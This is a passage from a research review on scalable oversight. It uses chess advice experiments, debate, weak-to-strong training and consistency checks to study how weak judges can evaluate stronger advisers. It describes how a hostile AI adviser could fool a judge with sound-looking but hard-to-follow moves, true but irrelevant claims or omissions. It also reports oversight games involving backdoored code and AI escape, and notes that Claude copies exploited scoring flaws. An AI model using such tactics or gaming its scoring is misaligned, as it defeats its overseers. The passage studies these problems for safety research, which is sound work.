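V(*s*) is the player's expected score when they continue alone from position *s*. Q(*s*, *a*) is their expected score when they play move *a* first and then continue alone. The best tip is the move with the highest Q. Stockfish searches for the move that leads to the best result, but assumes excellent play from then on.

To estimate Q and V, Narayanan and colleagues trained a Leela network on 256 million positions from human games on Lichess. The network uses the player's rating to help predict the next move and the result. The team then simulated the effect of a single tip in 100,000 positions at each of five rating levels. The tips chosen for human players beat Stockfish's at every level. The advantage was just over two percentage points for players rated 800 and about 0.3 points for those rated 2400, who can make better use of the engine's choice.

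The advantage of the human-oriented tips also shrank as the number of tips grew, because the player had less of the game to handle alone. These tips did better for simulated players rated 800 when they replaced up to half of the player's moves, but for simulated players rated 2400 they did better only when they replaced up to about 5% of the moves.

The team then tested single tips on 20 club players. Detecting differences as small as those in the simulation might have taken tens of thousands of games, so they used only positions where the model predicted that the human-oriented move had an advantage of at least 20 points over both Stockfish's move and the player's likely choice. Each participant played 30 games from these positions: ten after the human-oriented move, ten after Stockfish's and ten after the move a human had played. The opponent was the network, set to a similar rating.

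Below a rating of 2000, players did significantly better after the human-oriented move than after either alternative. At the lowest ratings, its advantage over Stockfish's move exceeded 35 points. Between 2000 and 2400, players did equally well after the human-oriented move and Stockfish's, although the model had predicted a large difference. The effect is therefore real for weaker players, but it is usually much smaller than in the positions selected for the experiment.

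In this experiment, the program played the recommended move before the participant's turn began, so participants never had to accept or reject advice. Weaker players can do badly after an engine's best move even when they have no recommendation to rely on, so laziness may not fully explain the decline that Poulidis and colleagues found after direct advice.

A move chosen to suit human players can score well below Stockfish's first choice. An experimenter who grades advice by Stockfish's score may therefore label good advice as flawed if the judge will finish the game.

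### Helping a player and beating the engine

Most of these experiments compare people who have advice with people who don't. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, calls an improvement on this comparison augmentation. Synergy is a stricter standard, under which the person and the machine together must outperform whichever of them does better alone. If T is the team's result, H the person's and A the adviser's, then

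augmentation = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, A).

The same test applies to Bouacida's human adviser, a master. The master's advice produced an augmentation of 9.6 points in both the stronger and weaker halves of the players. But the master alone was right 75% of the time, so synergy was −24 points for the stronger players and −33 for the weaker ones. A perfect judge would have had a synergy of about +9 points in the stronger half and +6 in the weaker, so the players did know some things that the master had missed, but they couldn't tell which.

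In Advanced Chess, human players consult engines during the game. People once hoped for synergy, with the engine calculating tactics and checking moves while the human contributed strategic judgment and suggested candidate moves. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* reports that tournament evidence suggests engines both substituted for human skill and complemented it, and warns against treating this history as a simple success or failure. It recommends that studies measure the person, the machine and the team wherever possible.

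If the adviser is honest and much stronger than the judge, the team will probably do worse than the adviser alone, because every sound recommendation the judge rejects hurts the team. The judge can still be worth having as a safeguard, but only if the adviser sometimes gives bad advice and the judge catches it.

### What honest advisers leave untested

Bouacida's players lost points when they kept their own answers against the master's. The same stubbornness would have protected them from a lying master, but experiments with honest advisers can measure only the loss, not that benefit. The data also can't show whether the players would have become more careful if they had known the master might lie.

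If a player is right 33% of the time alone, and an adviser is right 75% of the time if honest and never if hostile, following the adviser raises the player's accuracy by 42 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 33 in the second. The trust threshold is therefore 33 / (42 + 33), or 44%. The player should follow the advice if the chance that the adviser is honest is above 44%, and ignore it otherwise. When players disagreed with the master, they moved away from their own answers roughly half the time. Following a random half of the advice is never better than both following all of it and ignoring all of it, so partial trust helps only if the player can choose which half to follow.

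Honest errors also differ from planted ones. The casual player in Lebanon made mistakes because he misjudged the positions, and he had no reason to make his wrong answers look convincing. His rating was enough to identify him as a poor adviser, but a rating would not expose a hostile adviser as strong as the master, and players who had learned to trust high ratings would be easier to fool.

Explanations raise a similar problem, because Das and Chernova's reasons and Shymanski's real explanations described good moves. A liar can truthfully say that a move attacks the king and a rook but leave out the reply that refutes it, as Willis's lying adviser did with a series of checks. Beginners who rate empty explanations as highly as real ones may not notice the omission.

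A hostile adviser could also use a model of what the judge can follow up. It could choose, from the moves that the reference engine rates as sound, the one after which this judge is most likely to go wrong. Every recommendation would then be correct according to the answer key, and rejecting one would count as a false alarm.

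## Experiments in which a machine is the judge

Human judges are slow, get tired and remember what they have already seen, so researchers often use a weaker program as the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from language models for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. An experimenter can show a machine judge the same position a thousand times with different advice, and can change the capability gap by switching to a larger or smaller model.

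Using a machine as the judge only helps if it makes roughly the mistakes a person would make. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, warns that a test can be valid for one kind of subject and invalid for another. A dog would score zero on a written intelligence test, partly because it can't read. A language model that misreads a chess position may fail as a judge for a similar reason, and we would learn little from its failure about how people weigh advice.

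### Learning from a weaker model's answers

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small language model to stand in for human supervisors who must train an AI system more capable than themselves. A larger model learned from the small model's answers, some of which were wrong. The small model was more a teacher than a judge, but the experiment similarly tested how much a weak supervisor's poor judgment holds back a stronger system.

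In the chess version, the team at OpenAI trained a small model to find the first move of Lichess puzzles. They had it answer new puzzles, then trained a larger model on those answers, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. The result is the performance gap recovered:

recovery = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

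If the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the student 36%, and the copy trained on correct answers 60%, the recovery is 40%.

Recovery on chess puzzles was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, but it could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, recovery fell as the student grew, whereas on language tasks it rose. Burns and colleagues improved recovery in chess, especially for the largest students, by adding two intermediate models between the smallest and the largest, so that each model trained a slightly larger one.

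Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic about human supervisors. A future system may be very good at predicting what people would say, and so may copy human errors more readily than these students copied a small model's errors. The students had also been trained on a great deal of human writing, so they probably already had the skills they needed, and superhuman skills might be harder to bring out. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gains to complementary knowledge, meaning that the weak model has learned some things that the strong one hasn't. A person and a strong model would differ in other ways, so the gains might be larger or smaller.

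Later work got much better results on chess puzzles by discarding doubtful answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the weak model's internal activity whether each of its answers was right. They then trained the student only on the answers with the highest estimates. The table gives the percentage of test puzzles solved, with recovery calculated by Burns's formula.

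| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student, unfiltered answers | Student, filtered answers | Student, correct answers | Recovery, unfiltered | Recovery, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | 6.9 | 27.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 | 68% | 97% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion | 6.9 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 | 95% | 113% |
| OLMo2, 1 to 7 billion | 28.5 | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 | 35% | 52% |
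| OLMo2, 1 to 13 billion | 28.5 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 | 38% | 50% |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured recovery from the untrained student's score, which gives 76% for the largest OLMo2 student, compared with 50% when measured from the teacher's score. Every untrained model scored zero in their set-up, yet a teacher that was right only 7% of the time could bring the largest Qwen3 student to 38%, even without filtering. Much of the training may therefore have only taught students how to present moves they could already find.

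The filter itself is more relevant to judging. Given one right and one wrong answer from the small Qwen3 model, it ranked the right one higher 91% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9 under the bell-curve assumptions behind that measure. So a weak model's internal activity can indicate when its answer is likely to be right, and this might also help an experimenter decide which of a machine judge's verdicts to use. But the filter favoured easier puzzles, and a judge needs the most help with hard ones. It also needed examples with known answers, and it worked less well when the type of task changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

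Some moves that the filter accepted but the answer key marked wrong were good. Stockfish often scored them above the puzzle's official solution, and replacing them with the official moves made the students slightly worse. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also repeated the process through a chain of Qwen3 models, each teaching the next. The last model solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model taught it directly.

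Outside chess, progress has been uneven. EleutherAI, a research group, tried several methods and found possible signs of consistent improvement from only one, which rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset in seven days. Copies of the language model Claude, working as researchers, raised this to 97% after five more days. Anthropic found that the copies sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring in unexpected ways. The gains vanished in production, according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

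### Contradictions in an engine's verdicts

All these experiments need an answer key to measure success. A judge without one can still look for contradictions. If an engine scores a position as winning and its mirror image as drawn, a beginner can tell that at least one of the scores is wrong without knowing which.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr applied this idea to Leela in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Leela scored each position from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, after searching 400 positions. The researchers compared pairs of positions that should have the same or nearly the same score. A difference of 0.5 on this scale equals 25 percentage points of expected score.

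| Change to the position | Positions tested | Score differs by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

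Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move let White force mate. A judge could have caught this blunder by asking for a new estimate after the recommended move.

Eight times as much search reduced the contradictions by a factor of three to about seven but did not eliminate them. Fluri and colleagues used a program that repeatedly altered positions to make the contradictions larger. Against Leela with 1,600 positions per search, it found differences above 0.75 up to nine times as often as random sampling did. Stockfish also failed every type of check at least occasionally.

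The main weakness is that an engine can be consistently wrong. If KataGo rates an undefended ring of stones as safe, it will probably rate the mirror image as safe too. The failure rates in the table therefore don't measure what share of bad verdicts the checks would catch. Improving one kind of consistency also may not improve the others. When Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to make its forecasts of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, serious failures on that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

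### Choosing between a human-like player and an engine

A judge with two honest advisers could do well by learning when to follow each one. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, tested this with a simulated team of the 1900-rated version of Maia and a Leela network of similar strength, neither of which used search. When the two disagreed about a move, a selector chose between their suggestions. The idea came from "centaur" teams of people and engines, which consistently took first place in a series of tournaments between 2005 and 2008.

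Shoresh and Loewenstein compared several selectors over 1,000 games against a weakened Stockfish:

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Stockfish selector, searching one half-move deep | 0.48 |
| Stockfish selector, best result at any depth | 0.50 |
| Selector trained on the team's results | 0.54 |
| Selector that could simulate both players and the opponent | 0.80 |

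By the Elo formula, the trained selector made the team about 100 points stronger than Maia alone. Its input was the position, without the two suggested moves. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed during training, the researchers had the team finish the game from each suggested move, and the selector learned from the results. It also learned some chess, since it gave more weight to pieces under attack.

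Stockfish was a worse selector even though it was by far the strongest player involved. At its deepest setting, it would have scored 0.94 if it had chosen its own moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein think it overrated moves that it could have followed up but Maia and Leela could not. Narayanan's club players also had trouble following up Stockfish's best moves.

The selectors gained less when the gap between the two players was wider. The researchers kept Maia and tried three new Leela networks, each stronger than the last and each facing a stronger opponent. The trained selector and Stockfish both still outperformed Leela alone with the weakest of these networks, but neither did with the other two. The selector that could simulate everyone's play still gained considerably, though it rarely chose Maia's moves. Maia therefore still suggested some useful moves, but they were too rare for a realistic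 selector to find.

Even where the trained selector succeeded, it had learned from the results of both options in a great many positions, an advantage that reviewers of one-off plans lack.

### Whether language models can read the board

Many recent experiments use language models as judges. Unlike Maia and Leela, these models often make mistakes about where the pieces are. *LLM CHESS*, published in December 2025, had models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose legal moves at random. The models could ask for the board and a list of legal moves at any time. Models trained to reason at length before answering won 45% of their games on average, while the others won 0.7% and lost 72% because they failed to follow the instructions for making a move. The strongest model tested against an engine, OpenAI's o3 on a low reasoning setting, reached an Elo rating of about 758.

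Newer models do better, but results vary widely between them. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), GPT-5 solved 96% of mate-in-one puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro solved 84%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 16%. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a generally capable model will read the board correctly. All three models are older than the best models of December 2026, so these figures don't show the limit of what language models can do.

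Pleiss and colleagues tested models on 500 well-known opening positions, 500 positions reached by random moves, and 500 with pieces placed on random squares. The models played worse as the positions became less familiar. In the least familiar positions, models using little or no reasoning played no better than chance, and every model suggested illegal moves much more often. A judge might seem competent on common openings but fail on the unusual positions that a hostile adviser would choose.

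Good results on puzzles don't guarantee understanding. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) describes KinGPT, a tiny model that could only do chess puzzles. On a large sample of beginner-level puzzles, it beat recent language models trained on chess. The paper also reports that general-purpose models gave legal and correct answers more often when a separate program checked their moves.

Before an experiment, it would make sense to ask each machine judge where the pieces stand, which moves are legal and which pieces are under attack in the positions to be used. The experimenter could then report results separately for the positions the judge read correctly. Otherwise, a low detection rate could mean either that the judge was too easily persuaded or that it had misread the positions.

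### Checking a commentary claim by claim

A judge that misreads the board can be fooled by fluent writing. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) give an example of a chess commentary in which two of the three main claims were false. An earlier grading method, which uses a language model to mark the commentary as a whole, gave it 4.9 out of 5. The judge also had some engine analysis, but this was evidently not enough to make it check each claim. This single example doesn't show how often such failures happen.

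Hebbar and colleagues developed an alternative that splits a commentary into small claims and requires the judge to check them with chess tools. In one example from their paper, the claim is that a queen move centralises the queen, attacks a bishop and prepares an advance along a file. The tools confirm the first part, but show that the queen doesn't attack the bishop and that a pawn blocks the file. The judge therefore marks the whole claim as wrong.

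Hebbar and colleagues used this method to grade commentaries by several language models. Without tools, GPT-5.4 got 22.0% of the checkable details wrong, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 10.8% wrong. With tools, GPT-5.4's error rate fell to 9.2%.

They also recorded whether each commentary identified bad moves as bad. Of the 265 moves they scored, 41 were bad. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of bad moves that were criticised with the share of criticised moves that were bad. GPT-5.4 scored 12.5 without tools. A model would get that score if, for example, it caught 3 of the 41 bad moves and wrongly criticised 4 sound ones. Calling every move bad would score about 27. However, the prompt asked the model to explain the move as a chess instructor, which may have encouraged it to find merits in whatever had been played. A direct request to accept or reject the move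 might have produced more criticism.

With tools, GPT-5.4's score rose to 97.6. The tools included Stockfish, and the answer key also came from an engine, so this mostly shows that the model can repeat an engine's verdict, as Hebbar and colleagues point out. Giving a judge the reference engine would remove the capability gap. Tools that report only where pieces stand and which moves are legal would keep the judge from misreading the board but still leave it to judge the plan.

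Checking claims one by one can't catch a misleading omission such as the one in Willis's open debate. To measure omissions, Hebbar and colleagues compared commentaries with the key ideas in expert annotations. The best model, with tools, covered only 61% of those ideas. A judge assessing a new plan would have no expert annotations to compare it with.

### Debate on mate-in-one puzzles

Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, tried a form of debate on 200 mate-in-one puzzles. Two copies of a language model each proposed a move, saw the other's answer and revised their own. A third copy then acted as judge and gave the final answer. Averaged over five models with freely downloadable weights, the results were:

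| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One answer | 29.5% |
| One answer, with a prompt to reason step by step | 31.0% |
| Debate | 31.9% |
| Three answers, from which the model picks one | 33.0% |

None of the methods did significantly better than step-by-step reasoning, and debate used about three times as much computation, measured in weighted tokens. Results also varied by model. For instance, the share of puzzles DeepSeek V4 Flash solved was 6.5 percentage points lower with debate than with step-by-step reasoning.

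This is weak evidence against debate as Irving and colleagues proposed it. The copies were trying to agree on an answer, and neither had to defend an assigned move or refute the other's. The judge was also exactly as strong as the debaters. The low scores suggest that the models misread the board. They often couldn't find the mate even after comparing answers, though a program that knows only the rules of chess can check instantly whether a move gives mate. If the debaters and the judge all misread the board, arguing about it may not help.

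### People and models as judges of the same kind of debate

Carro and colleagues compared human and machine judges directly, using debates about science and technology instead of chess. They chose ten topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, with one true and one false statement per pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns each of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement before and after the debate. Each person judged only one debate, and about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

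| Judge and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People voting in groups after a debate, with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate produced statistically significant gains for humans and for GPT-5.2. The declines under consultancy and for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. In most other settings with machine judges, debate brought no comparable gain. Panels of models did not improve significantly either, even with more members.

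The paper's title therefore overstates the contrast. GPT-5.2 had much less room to improve than the human judges, but debate removed about 37% of its errors, compared with 28% of theirs. The people in the debate group also began below 50%, so they would have improved just by becoming unsure and guessing. That could account for about half of their 16-point gain. The consultancy group began near 50%, so it could not gain this way. With about 100 people per experiment on average, the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it is not clearly better than guessing.

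The results are still a serious problem for using machines in place of human judges. A researcher who tested debate only on GPT-5.2 would conclude that it helps, while one who used only Claude Sonnet 4 might conclude that it does harm. Neither result would have predicted how people did. Carro and colleagues conclude that fully automated training and oversight may be unreliable where the stakes are high.

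Machine judges remain useful for finding faults in an experiment's design and for choosing which conditions to test on people. To learn whether they can replace human judges in chess, an experimenter could give both kinds of judge the same positions and advice, and compare which flaws each misses. Equal detection rates would not show that they can, because a person and a model could each catch 60% of the flaws but miss different ones.

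## Whether results from games carry over to open-world plans

A procedure such as debate might help novices reject bad chess advice. No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether that result would transfer, that is, whether it would predict how well the procedure works for people who review other kinds of plan. The indirect evidence comes from comparing games with other plans, and from studies that tried one procedure on several tasks.

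### How games differ from other plans

Most of the differences between games and open-world plans make games easier to judge. Even a beginner can check whether a chess move is legal. A plan for an electricity grid may depend on a permit or a spare part that nobody can get, so the judge has to work out whether each step is possible before deciding whether it is wise.

The judge in a game also sees the same board as the adviser, so a dishonest adviser can hide only the consequences of a move. In other fields, the adviser often knows facts that the judge doesn't. That makes the judge's task harder, but it also lets an honest adviser contribute more than in chess, for example by settling an argument with a document the judge has never seen.

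Chess players agree on what counts as winning, but reviewers of open-world plans may disagree about what counts as success. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* gives the example of someone reviewing a draft law, who must read it carefully, predict its effects, and decide whether those effects serve the law's goals. An AI assistant could do the reading and predicting, but a person would still make the final decision, and that person may be attached to one detail or care too much about one outcome.

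A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so a judge who suspects that the adviser has left out the best one can go through them all. A judge can't do this with a plan for running a power grid, because nobody can list all the alternatives. In practice, being able to list every move helps less than it might seem, because weak players overlook good moves even when they can see every option.

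Chess also has an exact rule, minimax, for combining verdicts on separate lines of play, while research plans have no such rule. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that if reviewers split a research task into parts, the parts still require judgment, and existing oversight procedures can't recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated. For example, five findings that each look 90% reliable may all depend on the same faulty dataset.

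A chess adviser can affect only the board. It can't bribe the judge, alter the records the judge relies on, or act before the judge has decided.

In some ways, though, bad plans are harder to spot in games. A chess opponent looks for any mistake to exploit, whereas a bridge has no opponent looking for its weakest joint. A grid operator can try a plan in one district and stop if it goes badly, but a player can't take a move back. Most reviewers of real plans can also consult records and other experts, while a novice without an engine can't look up whether a new position is lost.

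Some of these differences can be tested within games. Miller and colleagues proposed moving on from chess to games that lack some of its features: two players, directly opposed interests, no element of chance, and full information. In one example, the judge has no opponent and chooses the inputs to a mathematical function to make its output as large as possible, but can only estimate that output. In another, the adviser is neither for nor against the judge, and its only goal is for the opponent's queen to be captured at some point. If the same methods of handling advice worked across many such games, researchers would have some reason to expect them to work with a powerful AI adviser. If the methods worked in only some games, researchers could look for the conditions under which they work and consult such an adviser only under those conditions.

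### Whether the judge may play a plan out

The volunteers who planned the 2023 chess trials disagreed about playouts. One proposed that when two advisers recommended different moves, the judge could have them play on from that position to see who won. Another wanted to do this every turn, with the advisers playing many full games and the judge copying the next move of whoever won most often. A liar could win these games only by playing good moves, so the judge would get a good move either way. The same volunteer suggested a betting market in which advisers staked money on a position and a playout settled the bets, so that liars would lose money faster.

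Zane rejected all of this because nobody can rehearse a real alignment plan. He would have let the judge consult a betting market among other novices, since real decision-makers could do something similar, but he expected someone to cheat by using an engine.

Critics repeated that advisers who argue about concrete moves are already playing out part of the game, and Zane agreed this was a problem. He thought real plans were complex enough that discussing one was different from trying it, but that chess was too simple for this to hold.

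Zane's ban suits plans that people can try only once, the kind he wanted to model. Many other plans allow some rehearsal. For example, engineers simulate bridges and programmers test their code. These rehearsals are less exact than a chess playout, which follows the real rules of the game. A simulation follows a model of the world, and a hostile adviser could put a plan's flaw where the model is wrong.

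An experimenter could imitate the imperfect simulation of open-world plans by letting judges play out advice only with a weak engine that misses certain tactics. Varying the engine's strength would show how much judges depend on reliable playouts. If their accuracy fell sharply as soon as the engine began to miss things, good results with perfect playouts would be a poor guide to how well people judge plans they can only simulate.

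### The same capability gap in different games

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) compared oversight across tasks at the same capability gap. In each of four games, one language model acted as overseer and another tried to defeat it. They measured general ability by Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site that calculates them from people's votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They also gave each model two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as attacker.

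Engels and colleagues assumed that a model's skill at a game stays flat until the model can play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off once it cannot improve further. They tested this with a simple form of Nim, in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count and the one who reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their results broadly followed the expected pattern. The game has no overseer, so the test did not measure how often oversight succeeds.

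For the other four games, the researchers estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then counts as trusted and oversees the next, and every step must succeed. Suppose a game favours overseers so much that an overseer succeeds 50% of the time against an attacker rated 400 points higher in general ability. If skill at the game rises point for point with general ability and the gap is split into two 200-point steps, each step succeeds 76% of the time, so the chain succeeds 58% of the time. With three equal steps, the chain succeeds 56% of the time.

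The table gives the estimates for a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right one of two answers | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help a group find the one hidden traitor | 13.5% |
| Backdoored code | Spot a program with a deliberately hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

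Debate scores far higher than the other three games, but mainly because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time. Engels and colleagues point this out, but they also say that random players almost never win the other games, which seems to be wrong for Mafia. In that game, five villagers face one traitor, who removes a player each night, and each day the group votes to expel someone. If the group chose whom to expel at random, it would expel the traitor in time in 38% of games that begin by day and 47% of those that begin at night. The estimate for Mafia is therefore well below chance, so the four figures don't show which task is easiest to oversee.

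The estimates for a gap of 400 points also go beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, so no overseer faced an attacker more than 274 points stronger. The estimates assume that the fitted lines continue unchanged beyond that gap.

The slopes of those lines are more informative. In debate, Mafia and the wargame, extra general ability helped overseers more than attackers. In backdoored code, the game most like spotting a planted flaw, it helped attackers more. Stronger attackers did better there only because they more often produced a flaw that worked, and their working flaws were no harder to detect. An experimenter who tested only debate would therefore have wrongly expected extra ability to help overseers more in code review too.

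The debate and wargame results also have weaknesses. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that Engels and colleagues kept the difficulty of the debate questions constant, so stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. In the wargame, another language model described each month's events and determined at the end whether the AI had escaped. It reused some plot elements, such as a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, who appeared in 12% of the transcripts. The outcome may depend on what that model treated as plausible, whereas the result of a chess game depends only on the rules.

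### Debate on other kinds of question

An older comparison had already shown that the value of debate depends on the task. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested 128 questions from each of nine sets. Debate beat consultancy on all nine when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, but it brought little or no benefit on other questions, including maths and logic.

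In chess, the judge can see the whole position, whereas in debates about hidden articles, the judge relies on the debaters to reveal facts. Success in those debates is therefore weak evidence that debate will help in chess. A failure in chess also would not mean that debate is useless when the debaters have facts to reveal.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model, the proposer, solved a problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added maths to the original tests on code and logic.

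The table shows each judge's macro-F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The score averages how well the judge identified right solutions and how well it identified wrong ones.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solution only | Solution and proposer's defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
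| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes because debate beat having the proposer defend its own solution. In maths, part of that advantage arose because the defence misled the judge. The gpt-oss judge did just as well with the solution alone as it did with debate. The result did not fully transfer even between two subjects with checkable answers. The same three gpt-oss and Qwen pairs appear under both code and maths, and the gpt-oss pair counts as a success in maths but a failure in code.

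Elasky and colleagues propose that for a critic to help, it must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must be capable enough to check the critic's points. In the pairs that failed on code, judges tended to summarise the critic's argument instead of testing it, and they checked the solution much less often when a critic was present. This explanation is still a hypothesis because the original study had only five pairs, and Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether it applies to tasks without checkable answers.

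Even the successful judges seem to have relied heavily on the critic. On one measure, the larger Qwen judge scored 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. A lying critic could therefore do great harm, but in these tests the critic chose its own side and had no reason to lie. One commenter said this made the procedure a more elaborate way of grading answers, not a true debate.

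Chess experimenters can measure both conditions before they start by comparing the critic's detection rate with the judge's and recording whether the judge tries the critic's reply on the board. If debate helps in chess only when both conditions hold, it would be reasonable to expect the same elsewhere and to check the conditions before relying on debate.

Which procedure works best may also depend on whether the advisers are honest. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two advisers looked for the exact point on which they disagreed, and either could change its position. On expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this procedure and 49.2% with ordinary debate. But the researchers assumed that advisers reason in good faith, and they expect both procedures to be vulnerable to dishonest ones. This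 result might not hold if some advisers lied, even on the same questions.

### When checking makes judges worse

In a small experiment from 2026, a judge that could check a few facts did worse than one that could check none. The experimenter had a language model describe three invented continents and write 106 questions about them. Two copies of another model, Llama 3.3 70B, read the descriptions and argued for opposite answers. The judge couldn't read the descriptions, but it could ask another copy of Llama whether they supported particular claims. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

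| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the debaters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Much smaller model | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

The figures for up to five checks each come from 318 debates, but the figure for 20 checks comes from only 39. The increase is clear for the larger judge but less certain for the smaller one, because the 318 debates included three on each question and so were not independent.

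About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes came from misleading answers by its fact-checker. In one case, the judge asked whether the text said that a penalty had been paid without dispute. The text mentioned the payment but not whether anyone had disputed it, and the fact-checker answered "no". This undermined an honest debater whose main point was true. A better fact-checker might avoid the problem.

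The smaller judge's mistakes are more worrying for chess. In about 80% of its new mistakes, it checked a claim by the liar that was true but irrelevant, and then trusted the liar's conclusion. A novice could make the same mistake after confirming that a recommended move gives check. The lying adviser in Willis's open debate also relied on a true but irrelevant claim. Experiments on fact checks in chess should therefore include true claims that don't support the recommended move.

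People can make a similar mistake when they do their own research. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first opinion, saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. After their research, they were more confident in its answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants who confirmed any part of GPT-4's reasoning took this as support for its conclusion.

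The chess players in Lebanon made the opposite mistake by ignoring good advice. The master and GPT-4 were each right 75% of the time, so anyone who always followed either one would have scored 75%. The chess players scored far lower, while Recchia's participants finished at 73% or 74%, depending on whether they also received research questions written by GPT-4. Trusting GPT-4 did little harm to the participants' overall scores, but it left them poorly protected when GPT-4 was wrong.

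Several things could explain the difference. Tournament players have their own opinions about a position and may not want to give them up, while few of Recchia's participants knew much about surgery or Lojban. The chess players also had very little time and saw no reasoning, while Recchia's participants had 20 minutes to look for support for a written argument. Neither experiment varied these conditions, so the results don't show which ones mattered.

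A judge's tendency to be too trusting or too suspicious may not transfer from one task to another, even if the ability to tell good advice from bad does. Training that made chess players more willing to accept advice would help them, but it could make Recchia's participants even more confident in wrong answers. Experimenters should compare discrimination (d′) and the judge's cutoff for accepting advice separately across tasks.

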